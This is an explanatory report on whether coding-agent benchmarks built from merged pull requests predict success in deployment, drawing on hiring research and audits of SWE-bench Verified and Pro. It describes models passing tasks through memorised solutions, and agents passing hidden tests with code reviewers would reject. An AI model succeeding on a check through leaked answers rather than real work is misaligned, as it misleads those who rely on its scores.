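# Whether coding agent benchmarks built from finished human work predict performance in deployment

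## How finished work becomes a test, and what it would mean for the test to predict

A coding agent is a language model that works on a programming task over many steps, reading and editing files and running commands and tests. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that are graded automatically. Many benchmarks are built from finished human work. Their builders take a code change that a software project has already accepted, restore the project to its state just before the change, and ask an agent to make the change again. An agent's pass rate is the share of tasks on which its change passes the benchmark's grader. AI companies publish pass rates when they release a model, and readers take them as a sign of how useful the model will be.

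In everyday use, by contrast, a developer types a short request, looks at the result, realises she wanted something else, and asks again. Whether a pass rate predicts success in that kind of work is an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on what "predict" means.

It also depends on what "the agent" means. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and limits, and it can matter as much as the model. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compared leaderboard entries for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The model solved 58.0% of the tasks in one harness and 79.8% in another. A pass rate therefore measures a model and a harness together, and a developer who runs the same model in a different harness has a different agent for purposes of prediction.

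### From a bug fix to a benchmark task

Many software projects take in changes through pull requests, which are proposed code changes that their authors submit for review before anyone merges them into the project. The people responsible for the project, called maintainers, decide which changes to merge. According to GitHub's help page *About pull requests*, reviewers usually comment on particular lines, the author updates the code in response, and the change goes in once the reviews and automatic checks are satisfactory.

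Take an invented project that records temperatures. It contains this function, in the language Python:

```python
def average(readings):
    return sum(readings) / len(readings)
```

Given an empty list, the function divides by zero and the program crashes. A user files an issue, which is a public ticket for a bug or a wish: "average() crashes when there are no readings. Please fix." A contributor opens a pull request that makes the function return 0 for an empty list. A maintainer objects that zero degrees is a real temperature, so nobody could tell a cold day from a broken sensor. The contributor tries again, and now the function halts with a clear error message. Another maintainer points out that the nightly report would then halt as well. They settle on returning `None`, Python's marker for "no value". The contributor adds a test, and the maintainers merge this:

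```python
def average(readings):
    if not readings:
        return None
    return sum(readings) / len(readings)
```

A benchmark builder who finds the pull request a year later can turn it into a task by borrowing four things.

1. *The starting code.* The builder restores the project as it stood just before the pull request, crash included.
2. *The written request.* The builder copies the text of the issue, which becomes the agent's instructions.
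3. *The reference solution.* The builder separates the contributor's edits to the program from the edits to its test files. The program edits are the gold patch: the accepted human change, which shows that the task has a solution. The agent does not see it.
4. *The grader.* The contributor's tests, together with older ones from the same file, become hidden tests, which the agent does not see either. Suppose that one checks that `average([])` returns `None`, and another that `average([2, 4])` still returns 3. The builder runs both on the old code, where the empty-list test fails, and again with the gold patch in place, where both pass. If no test had gone from failing to passing, the builder would have thrown the task out.

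The agent receives the starting code and the request, then returns its own change. The task counts as solved if every hidden test passes, even if the change looks nothing like the gold patch.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced this recipe, and *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) lists the same four parts for a later version of the benchmark. Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects and ended with 2,294 tasks, roughly one in forty. They kept a pull request only if maintainers had merged it, it resolved an issue, it changed a test file, and at least one test went from failing to passing.

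The task in the temperature example no longer includes the zero, the error message, the nightly report or the conversation in which people changed their minds. Benchmark builders have a good reason to leave some of this out. Jimenez and colleagues include only the issue comments written before the pull request's first commit, because later comments might give away the solution. But the decision to return `None` came later, so the request is underspecified, meaning that it omits information needed to settle what a correct result is. An agent that raises a clear error message fails, though a sensible programmer might do the same. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* traces faulty benchmark tasks to the fact that people wrote the issues and pull requests for one another, often over long exchanges, so the description, the code and the tests do not always fit together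 as a self-contained exercise.

Such benchmarks are harder than real work in one respect, because a wrong guess is final, whereas a developer would have told the agent "not zero" and let it try again. They are easier in other respects, because before the builder selects a task, somebody has established that the bug is real, that it is worth fixing, that one modest change will fix it, and that a test can check the result. Gorinova and colleagues call the construction "doubly anchored", because the builder selects the input for being a well-formed issue and grades the output against the tests of one particular solution. They add that hidden tests cover only behaviour, so an agent can pass them all with code that a reviewer would immediately reject. Some of these differences lower the pass rate relative to real work and some raise it, and finding the net effect requires comparing benchmark scores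 with outcomes in deployment.

### Predictor and criterion

Psychologists who study hiring have been making such comparisons for about a century, and their vocabulary works well here. A *predictor* is a measurement used to forecast an outcome, which is called the *criterion*. An employer might use a critical reasoning test as the predictor and the quality of an employee's decisions on the job as the criterion. For coding agents, the predictor is the pass rate and the criterion is useful work in deployment.

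*Predictive validity* is how well the predictor forecasts the criterion. Researchers usually give it as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) illustrates a middling correlation of 0.40 between test scores and job performance with 400 hypothetical workers. In this example, 98% of high scorers do adequate work or better, compared with 53% of low scorers. The test is informative, but 2 of the 100 low scorers are superior workers. For coding agents, the equivalent figure is the correlation between pass rate and field success across a set of agents. Each agent is one data point, so a study of ten agents has only ten, while a hiring study may have hundreds.

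All of this assumes that researchers can measure the criterion, useful work. No database records it directly, so they have to use stand-ins such as the merge rate, which is the share of changes that a project's maintainers accept or say they would accept. Stand-ins typically go wrong in two ways.

*Criterion contamination* occurs when influences unrelated to real performance affect the outcome measure. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, gives the example of a supervisor who rates an employee's decisions after learning that the employee got a top score on the reasoning test. The rating may then reflect the score as much as the decisions. The same could easily happen in code review. If reviewers know which agent leads the public rankings and approve its pull requests with little scrutiny as a result,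 the merge rate will follow the pass rate for reasons unrelated to the code, and the benchmark will appear to predict better than it does. Contamination can also make a good predictor look poor, as when overloaded maintainers add noise by letting good pull requests lapse at random. The National Research Council considers contamination most serious when the irrelevant influence correlates with the predictor, as the reviewers' knowledge of the rankings does.

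*Criterion deficiency* means that the outcome measure leaves out parts of real performance. The American armed services long checked their entrance tests against training grades. Those grades came mostly from written exams, so they could omit the handling of equipment, which may be crucial on the job. A merge rate similarly leaves out how many times a developer had to correct the agent before the change was fit to submit, and whether the change broke something a month later.

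### Contamination of the training data is a separate problem

In writing about AI, "contamination" nearly always means *training-data contamination*, a model's exposure to benchmark tasks or their solutions during training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares it to giving students the questions and answers before an exam. Benchmarks made from public pull requests are especially vulnerable because the gold patch is on the web and can end up in any model's training data.

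*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports tests of four base models, which are language models before the further training that turns them into assistants. After answering a benchmark question, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, went on to write out other questions from the same test that were not in its input. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, along with the reference solutions. When the researchers marked every leaked example wrong across 20 benchmarks, the model's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place among the four to last. This correction is harsh, because the model could surely have solved some of the leaked problems without having seen them. Still, a leak of this size can plausibly change a ranking as well as inflate a score.

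Training-data contamination is like a job applicant getting the answers before a hiring test. It makes the test score unreliable but doesn't affect the record of job performance. Criterion contamination is like a supervisor seeing the applicant's test score before rating their work. This biases the record of job performance, though the test score may still be accurate. Fresh, private tasks address leaks into training but not biased reviewers, and hiding the agents' names from reviewers doesn't address memorised solutions. Because "contamination" alone could now mean either problem, the rest of this report uses the full terms.

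### Level, order and change

Even if both measurements are clean, a pass rate might predict three different things. It might predict the *level* of success in the field, so that an agent that passes 80% of the tasks succeeds at about 80% of real requests. It might predict the *order* of models, so that the model with the higher pass rate also does better in the field. Or it might predict *change* over time, so that when pass rates rise by 30 points, we could estimate how much work in the field improves.

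Here are invented figures for three models, running in the same harness.

| Model | Benchmark pass rate | Success rate in the field |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% |
| B | 65% | 36% |
| C | 80% | 39% |

The benchmark ranks the three models correctly, but its pass rates are too high for every model, by 20 points for A and by 41 for C. If A, B and C are successive releases from one company, the benchmark also exaggerates the improvement, since the pass rate rose 30 points while the success rate in the field rose 9. The correlation between the two columns is still 0.98, because correlation measures how closely the points fit a straight line, regardless of the line's slope or the gap between the two sets of numbers. A team can rely on this benchmark to choose among the three models, but a manager who plans for an 80% success rate and cuts human review time to match will leave too little time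 for review.

A benchmark can also predict the average correctly and still get the ranking wrong. If the field rates had been 68%, 65% and 62%, their average would have equalled the benchmark average of 65%, but the order would have been reversed.

The pattern in the table has a real precedent in image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14%, but the order of the models hardly changed. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one.

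Recht and colleagues concluded that models scored lower on the new photographs because those photographs were a little harder. If the cause had been researchers tuning their models to the old photographs, the later models, which had been through more rounds of tuning, should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost less than the earlier ones. Keeping only the easiest of the new candidates recovered the old accuracies almost exactly, so the level of accuracy depended on small details of how people had picked the examples. That is a reason to worry about reading a level of performance off a benchmark that keeps one pull request in forty.

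Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, use the ImageNet results to argue that inferences from rankings are safer than inferences from absolute scores. The argument is sound, but it rests on evidence researchers gathered by testing the same models on several image collections, and nothing guarantees that it holds for other benchmarks. The new ImageNet test was also a benchmark made in the same way as the old one, whereas a developer's working day differs much more from a set of merged pull requests. The ImageNet results are therefore only a reason to expect that benchmarks will predict coding agents' rankings in deployment better than their absolute performance.

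In the criterion, too, level is harder to measure than rank order. *K-Bench* (2026), which scores agents on real scientific requests, used three language models as judges. The judges ranked 1,602 runs in nearly the same order, but two of them scored two of the nine models at 8 or higher on the scoring scale, while the third scored none that high. A field study that relies on such judges could show which agent is better without showing how good any of them is.

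### What current benchmarks claim to measure

When a public ranking and experience in the field disagree, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises first asking whether the two represent the same work. That is difficult if the benchmark's builders never said what they were measuring, and most have not. In *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (November 2026), Berndt, Ralph and colleagues collected the nine coding benchmarks that appear in the reports for three recent models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. They set aside FrontierSWE because the blog post introducing it contained too little information. The builders of two of the remaining eight explicitly said what their benchmarks measure, and Berndt and colleagues had to infer it from the tasks for the other six.

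Seven of the eight benchmarks report task pass rates. In the eighth, Vibe Code Bench, agents build whole web applications and are scored on the share of user workflows that work. Two of the seven, FrontierCode and SWE-Atlas, also have a language model judge the code against written criteria. The labels, whether stated or inferred, are broad, such as "software engineering capability". Berndt and colleagues object that writing code that passes tests is poor evidence of the ability to understand requirements, design a system or maintain one.

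Only some of the nine are made from finished work. SWE-bench Multilingual, SWE-bench Multimodal and SWE-bench Pro are built with versions of the method described above. Of the three reports, only the one for Claude Opus 5.5 includes them. All three reports include DeepSWE, whose tasks people wrote from scratch. Findings about reconstructed pull requests therefore apply directly to some of the scores in a 2026 model announcement and only by analogy to others.

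The survey records what each benchmark claims to measure, its main metrics and descriptive facts about its tasks. It acknowledges that it did not systematically audit how the builders had validated their benchmarks, or fit the statistical models that would test whether several scores reflect one underlying ability. It cautions that this does not imply that no one has done such work, and it does not call any of the benchmarks invalid. The evidence it lists as justifying reading a pass rate as a broad capability includes predictive relationships, meaning data on whether the scores forecast related outcomes.

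## Case 1: work-sample tests in hiring

Psychologists have studied for decades whether scores on work-sample tests, which closely resemble coding benchmarks, predict later outcomes. In these tests, an applicant or employee does a piece of the job under standard conditions, and an examiner scores the result. *Work Samples as Measures of Performance* (Smith, 1991) describes one that Campion built in 1972 for maintenance mechanics at a food-processing company. The mechanics installed pulleys and belts, repaired a gearbox, aligned a motor, and fitted a bushing into a sprocket, while the examiner checked off each step. Supervisors separately rated the same mechanics on their use of tools, accuracy, and overall mechanical ability. The work-sample scores correlated with all three ratings. The mechanics also took several written tests, including one of mechanical comprehension, but none correlated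 significantly with any rating.

### Samples and signs

In 1968 Wernimont and Campbell set out the rationale for work-sample tests. They distinguished tests used as *signs* of a predisposition to behave in some way from tests used as *samples* of the behaviour itself. For a mechanic, an intelligence test is a sign and repairing a broken gearbox is a sample. They held that past performance is the best predictor of future performance, so an employer should first search an applicant's work history for examples of what the job requires, and use a work sample or simulation if there are none.

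Asher and Sciarrino made a similar argument in 1974, which they called *point-to-point correspondence*. The more elements a test shares with a job, the better it should predict performance in that job. By this standard, a task made from a merged pull request corresponds only partly to a programmer's job, because it includes the code and the bug but not the conversation about the fix.

Asher and Sciarrino reviewed more than 60 studies. For tests of physical tasks, such as operating a sewing machine, 70% of the correlations with job proficiency were 0.40 or higher, compared with 41% for verbal tests, such as writing business letters. They noted that experience, as well as elements shared by the test and the job, could explain these correlations. A work sample may pick out people who do well on both because they have done the task before, and who may have no more aptitude than anyone else.

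A test that closely resembles the job may also fail to predict performance. In 1971 Inskeep gave sewing-machine operators three tests that were almost identical to parts of their work: aligning and clipping pieces of cloth, threading needles, and sewing along a pattern. Each test was scored by the time taken, so if operators who were faster on the tests earned more at piece rates, the correlations between times and earnings should have been clearly negative. They were −0.02, −0.06 and −0.08. Smith suspects that earnings were a poor measure of performance, which is plausible, but Inskeep offered no explanation.

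### From 0.54 to 0.33

Two reviews in 1984 pooled the correlations between work-sample scores and performance. Hunter and Hunter reported an average of 0.54, and Schmitt and colleagues reported 0.378. Smith suggests the averages differ because Hunter and Hunter included a lot of unpublished data, while Schmitt and colleagues took theirs from two journals.

The higher number became the standard one. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, summarised 85 years of research on 19 ways of choosing employees and gave work samples a validity of 0.54, the highest of the well-known methods. They described their article as, in one sense, an expansion and update of Hunter and Hunter's, so their 0.54 appears to repeat the earlier figure rather than independently confirm it.

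In *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity*, Roth, Bobko and McFarland (2005) reviewed the literature again and concluded that the validity was about 0.33, lower than psychologists had thought. The older reviews had serious faults. Roth and colleagues point out that Hunter and Hunter left no record of which studies they used, so nobody could check their figure of 0.54. Only seven of the studies that Schmitt and colleagues analysed used job performance as the outcome. Asher and Sciarrino combined very different tests, and counted some quizzes on common facts of law as work samples.

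Seventeen years later, Sackett, Zhang, Berry and Lievens revised the estimates for the whole field. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) restates the results and answers critics. Its figure for work samples is also 0.33.

| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Value exceeded in about nine settings out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
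| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

If an employer hires the higher scorer of two applicants picked at random, the drop in validity from 0.54 to 0.33 lowers her chance of getting the better worker from 68% to 61%, assuming that test scores and job performance follow bell curves. Choosing by coin toss would give her a 50% chance.

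Wernimont and Campbell's general idea held up fairly well in the revision. The five best predictors are all specific to the job, which Sackett and colleagues read as support for samples over signs. But work samples lead mental ability tests by only 0.02 in the table. The gap widens if the figure for mental ability is replaced with the 0.23 from a newer analysis of 113 studies from this century, but Sackett and colleagues list no comparable update for work samples, and that figure might also fall.

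### Correcting for noisy ratings and missing applicants

Most of these figures are adjusted correlations rather than directly observed ones. Psychologists want to know how well a test would predict true performance among all applicants, but they usually have only one supervisor's ratings of current employees. They make one correction for error in the ratings and another for the missing applicants.

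The first deals with *criterion reliability*, which is how consistently the outcome measure ranks people. If two supervisors rate the same employees and their ratings correlate at 0.60, the reliability is 0.60. The noise in the ratings hides part of the test's relationship with performance, and dividing by the square root of the reliability puts it back:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\text{criterion reliability}}}$$

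Suppose a work sample at an invented factory correlates at 0.30 with supervisors' ratings. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.60, the corrected correlation is 0.30 divided by the square root of 0.60 (0.775), or 0.39. A lower reliability gives a larger correction, so a researcher who picks the lowest available estimate to be cautious ends up with a higher validity. Sackett and colleagues first used 0.60 for assessment centres, which put candidates through a series of simulated management tasks. When they switched to 0.46, a newer figure for ratings of managers, the estimated validity of assessment centres rose from 0.29 to 0.33, although the underlying correlations had not changed.

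The second correction deals with *range restriction*. If the factory hires only people who did well on the test, its employees have similar scores. The remaining differences in their performance then come mostly from other things, and the test looks less useful than it was for choosing among the applicants. The size of the correction depends on *U*, the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among the people hired:

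$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{U r}{\sqrt{1 + (U^2 - 1)\,r^2}}$$

Suppose the standard deviation is 15 points among the factory's applicants and 10 among its employees, so U is 1.5. The correction then raises 0.39 to 0.53. Sackett and colleagues advise correcting for reliability first, because the reliability estimate normally comes from people already hired. The factory would get 0.55 if it made the corrections in the opposite order.

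An error in U matters more. If the true ratio was 1.1, the answer should have been 0.42 instead of 0.53. The formula also assumes that the employer hired on this test alone, which Sackett and colleagues say almost never happens. Other formulas cover cases where the employer also used something else.

The 2022 critique was mainly about how reviewers estimated U. In a *predictive* study, researchers test applicants and measure their performance later, so they can compare the spread of scores before and after hiring. In a *concurrent* study, they test current employees and usually have no applicant scores. About 80% of the studies in the reviews were concurrent. Reviewers had typically calculated an average U from the few studies that reported one, most of them predictive, and applied it to every study.

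That overcorrects, because the employees in a concurrent study were rarely hired through the test being studied. The employer may have relied on an interview and a manager's hunch. Unless those correlate strongly with the new test, hiring has barely narrowed the range of scores on it. Sackett and colleagues therefore made no correction where they had no sound basis for estimating U, and accepted that some of their validity estimates would be too low.

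Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, objected that range restriction can be substantial in concurrent studies too, and set out conditions under which it is. Sackett and colleagues agree that this can happen, but calculate that it requires a correlation above 0.70 between the new test and whatever the employer originally used to select applicants, and an employer who hired at most one applicant in ten. They find it implausible that the average study in the reviews met both conditions. Other critics hold that most concurrent studies need correcting for range restriction, and that many report the standard deviations required to do it.

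The disagreement is about how employers chose their staff, often decades ago, and many of the original studies lack this information. It makes only a limited difference to the estimate for work samples. Roth and colleagues had already arrived at about 0.33 in 2005, so the later argument about range restriction cannot account for all of the fall from 0.54. For this formula to raise 0.33 back to 0.54, U would have to be about 1.8, meaning that applicants' scores were nearly twice as spread out as employees'. A smaller correction would put the validity between the two, and 0.33 may well be a little low.

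### Best behaviour and ordinary days

A mechanic who repairs a gearbox in front of an examiner is probably trying harder than he does on an ordinary workday. Cronbach had separated tests of *maximum performance*, which measure what people can do, from tests of *typical performance*, which measure what they do from day to day. In 1988 Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli applied the distinction to job performance. Performance is near its maximum when people know that someone is evaluating them, accept an instruction to do their best, and have to keep up the effort only briefly. It is typical when none of these conditions holds, and most situations fall somewhere in between.

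Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli studied supermarket cashiers, whose speed is easy to measure in items processed per minute. They compared the cashiers' speed over ordinary weeks with their speed in a test lasting minutes, when they knew they were being measured. The two speeds correlated only slightly, according to Cascio and Aguinis (2001), in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*.

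Noise in the everyday measure cannot explain this low correlation. Cashiers' speeds in any two weeks had an average correlation of 0.80, and the four weeks together had a reliability of 0.95. With that reliability, even a perfect test of everyday speed would have had a correlation of 0.97 with the four-week measure. Error in the short test may have lowered the correlation more, but the cashiers who were fastest on the test were often not the fastest in everyday work. Across later studies of various jobs and tasks, the correlation between typical and maximum performance was about 0.42.

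The usual explanation is that a test reduces differences in motivation, so results mainly reflect differences in ability. Klehe and Anderson (2007), in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, tested this explanation on 138 people who spent an hour and a half looking up the prices of computer equipment on two retailers' websites. The task was so dull that eight others quit. During the part of the session designed to bring out maximum performance, participants put in more effort. Their results then correlated more strongly with their knowledge and skill, and less strongly with how hard they worked.

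Klehe and Latham (2008), in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. They had 167 business students rate one another's teamwork, once for a five-day period of maximum performance and once for typical performance. Ability predicted both sets of ratings, while motivation predicted only the ratings of typical performance.

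Employers generally test applicants' maximum performance and then judge them on their typical performance. Cascio and Aguinis think this mismatch helps explain why selection methods rarely exceed a validity of about 0.50. The size of the effect is hard to estimate. According to Klehe and Latham, Sackett complained in 2007 that hardly any study had cleanly compared maximum and typical performance, using the same kind of task, level of detail and point in time, with reliable measures of both.

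### What counts as doing the job well

Everything so far depends on the outcome measure, and psychologists have written about bias in such measures since at least Brogden and Taylor's work in 1950. If a supervisor knows the test scores, her ratings can make the test look much more predictive than it is. Suppose the true correlation between test and performance is 0.33. The supervisor observes performance perfectly, but unconsciously gives credit for the test score as well, with 0.3 times the weight she gives to performance. The correlation between test and rating is then 0.56, which is higher than the estimate that the field has spent decades revising downwards.

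Correcting for reliability would make this worse, because the formula removes random noise but not the supervisor's systematic bias. If a second supervisor has also seen the scores, the two may agree closely, which would make the ratings look even more trustworthy.

Supervisors can also change the performance itself. The National Research Council describes a supervisor who spends most of her time helping the slower workers and leaves the good ones alone. The gap between the two groups narrows, which makes the test seem less predictive. Another supervisor, under pressure to get work done, gives the important jobs to her best people and trivial ones to the rest, which can make the test seem more predictive. A team that gives its hardest tickets to the highest-ranked coding agent and then compares success rates could get a misleading result for a similar reason.

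Bias in work-sample ratings can depend on what raters are asked to judge. In a 1974 laboratory study by Hamner and colleagues, students gave one overall score to each person stocking a grocery shelf. Some people shelved 48 cans in three minutes and others 24. Actual performance explained 30% of the variation in the scores, and the race and sex of the people involved explained 23%. In 1979, Brugnoli and colleagues had mechanics rate videotaped job applicants and found racial bias only in overall ratings of a task irrelevant to the job. The bias did not appear when the mechanics rated a relevant task, or when they recorded specific behaviours before giving an overall rating.

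Researchers can avoid relying on fallible supervisors by using another test as the criterion. Robertson and Kandola reviewed such studies in 1982 and found some very high correlations, with a median of 0.75 between decision-making exercises and performance in an assessment center. They warned that these correlations may reflect reliability more than validity, because the studies compare one job-like test with another and researchers must still infer how either relates to the job. The same warning applies to a coding benchmark whose builders validate it by showing that it ranks models as other benchmarks do.

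Validity can also fade with time. In 1975 Siegel and Bergman gave short lessons in a machinist's tasks to Navy recruits who had failed the written entrance test for machinists' school, and scored them on what they had learned. Nine months later these scores predicted five of seven measures of job skill better than the Navy's written tests did. At 18 months they predicted none of the seven, while the written tests predicted six. Only 34 of the original 99 recruits were available by then, and other psychologists criticised the statistics. But a larger follow-up also found weaker prediction at 18 months than at nine. Siegel and Bergman argued that this happens because specific training helps people start a job, while general abilities matter more later.

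Workers' ranking by output can change even in a routine job. Cascio and Aguinis cite a 1990 study by Deadrick and Madigan, who followed sewing-machine operators week by week. The correlation between two measurements of the operators' output fell as the interval between them grew. A test whose ranking matched the operators' output perfectly in the first month would have matched it less closely by the fifth.

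### From employees to software agents

Some of the difficulties in hiring research should be easier to overcome with coding agents. Researchers can run an agent on the same task a hundred times from the same starting point, which averages out the luck of a single run. They can also give identical copies of the agent a benchmark and a set of real requests in the same week, which comes close to the clean comparison that Sackett found missing. And they can put a weak agent to work for the sake of the experiment, whereas employers don't hire weak applicants just to measure a correlation more accurately.

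If researchers only observe the agents that developers already use, however, range restriction is a problem again, because developers mostly choose models that score well. Suppose that pass rates correlate at 0.80 with field success across all available models, but the scores of the models in common use are only a third as spread out. The same formula, run backwards, gives a correlation of about 0.41 among those models. A benchmark could therefore separate strong models from weak ones well and still be of little help to a developer choosing between the top two.

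Coding agents can also show a gap between typical and maximum performance, though not because they slack off when unobserved, as a cashier might. A similar gap can arise when people test an agent in a carefully tuned harness with a generous budget of time and computing, then deploy it with tighter limits. Researchers can measure this gap by rerunning the benchmark under users' conditions.

Memorisation is a worse problem for agents than for people. Sackett and colleagues note that applicants can improve on work samples through study and practice. A mechanic who practises on gearboxes gets better at repairing them, but a model that has memorised a gold patch may be no better at fixing the next bug. Asher and Sciarrino's worry about experience is also more serious for agents, because a model's experience may consist of having already seen the test task.

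Hiring research also provides almost no evidence on whether test scores predict the actual rate of success on the job. No employer expects a mechanic who completes 80% of the steps in a test to succeed at 80% of repairs, since the test and the job are measured on different scales. The work-sample literature doesn't support treating a coding agent's benchmark pass rate as a forecast of its success rate in deployment, although that is an easy inference to make because both are percentages of tasks.

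The number of agents compared also limits how precisely a study can estimate a benchmark's predictive value. If a study of 400 employees finds a correlation of 0.33, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.41. With ten agents, the same correlation has an interval from −0.38 to 0.79, which is compatible with both a very good benchmark and one that tends to rank agents backwards. Running each agent a thousand times makes its score more precise but leaves the number of agents at ten. If several of them are successive releases from one company, they are likely to share strengths and weaknesses, so the study provides less information than one with ten independent agents.

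## Case 2: SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

A work-sample test predicts poorly if the examiner marks good work as wrong, or if some applicants have seen the answers. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two of the most widely used benchmarks made from finished human work, had both problems. OpenAI promoted each in turn, then audited it and withdrew its support. The audits checked pass rates against the tasks, not against outcomes in deployment. They show how well pass rates measure coding ability, which limits how well those rates could predict anything else.

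### From 2,294 tasks to 500 to 1,865

When Jimenez and colleagues released SWE-bench in 2023, the best model they tested, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. A search program picked out files that shared words with the issue, and Claude 2 wrote its whole change from those files rather than working as an agent. By August 2024 the best agents had reached 20%, but OpenAI suspected that many of the remaining tasks were close to impossible.

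OpenAI had 93 Python developers review a random sample of 1,699 tasks (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 for two faults: an issue that left out necessary information, and hidden tests that would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three rated it 2 or 3 for either fault. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for underspecified issues and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in all. It drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

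One unfair task came from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue reports that a function ignores its `copy` setting. To pass, the agent's change must print a warning, word for word, about which version deprecated the setting and which will remove it. The contributors chose that wording in the pull request discussion, which the agent cannot see.

Filtering the tasks roughly doubled GPT-4o's best score, from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Some of the increase came from a larger share of easy tasks, but pass rates also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the reviewers had removed impossible ones.

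*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), by Deng, Da and colleagues at Scale AI, extended the method to larger changes. Scale AI produces data for training and testing models. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects and leaves out trivial edits. Its gold patches average 107 lines across four files, compared with 33 lines across fewer than two files in the original SWE-bench.

Deng and colleagues also tried to keep the solutions out of training data. The 731 public tasks come from projects with copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. Deng and colleagues expected these licences to discourage AI companies from training on the code. They kept another 858 tasks unpublished as a reserve, and 276 come from private code bought from startups.

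To deal with ambiguity, people rewrote each task's description and added a list of requirements based on the hidden tests. Where necessary, they also listed the functions and classes that the tests call. In one task, the agent has to make Google Books a backup source of data for Open Library, an online book catalogue. The requirements include a function named `stage_from_google_books`, a name that a programmer could not have known to use.

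Without this extra information, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that accept only a narrow range of solutions. They acknowledge that real tasks can be underspecified, and that their standard setting measures how well a model implements a detailed description rather than how well it resolves ambiguity. Developers asking for a new feature seldom name functions that don't exist yet, so it is hard to read either set of scores as a success rate in deployment.

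### Correct solutions that fail

The best score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or by flawed tasks, so it audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

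In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow, meaning that they enforced details of one particular solution. The task pylint-4551 is an example. Pylint is a tool for checking Python code, and it includes a program called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The accepted fix happened to include a new helper function, `get_annotation`, and the hidden test file begins by importing it:

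```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

That name does not appear in the issue. An agent can make pyreverse read type hints correctly and still fail if it gives its helper function a different name or doesn't write one, because Python stops with an import error at this line before running any of the tests in the file.

In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide, covering behaviour that wasn't in the task description. For example, the task sympy-18199 concerns `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)`, a function in the mathematics library SymPy that looks for numbers whose *n*th power leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *p*. A user noticed that it misses zero when zero is a valid answer, as with *a* = 17 × 17, *n* = 5 and *p* = 17, where the remainder is 0.

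The contributor who fixed the missing zero also fixed two other issues in the same pull request. The pull request also made the function work when *p* is not prime. The hidden tests cover all three issues, but the agent sees only the report about the missing zero. OpenAI found that models often fixed that issue and then failed the tests for the other two.

The 82 flawed tasks, which evidently got past three reviewers each, make up 16.4% of Verified. An agent that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%, not far above the record of 80.9%. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, had estimated a lower error rate of 5% to 10% after checking 40 tasks that none of five leading agents could solve.

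OpenAI chose its 138 tasks because a model often failed them, so the audit could reveal little about tests that are too easy to pass. Wang, Pradel and Liu, cited by Gorinova and colleagues, found that 7.8% of passing changes failed other tests written by the project's developers, and that 29.6% behaved differently from the gold patch. Such errors raise the pass rate, which is a separate issue from whether maintainers would merge the code.

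An agent that has seen the accepted solution can pass a flawed task that a better programmer would fail, so flawed tasks can change the ranking of the models. If no agent could pass them, they would lower every model's score equally and leave the ranking intact.

### Remembered solutions

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Those tasks add 6.2 percentage points to its score, slightly more than the record score rose over the previous six months.

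One of the tasks OpenAI describes, django-14725, comes from the web framework Django. Its tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, and inferred that the hidden tests would check for it. Knowing Django's release notes is useful for building websites with Django, but an agent helping a programmer write the next version of Django can't recall release notes that don't exist yet.

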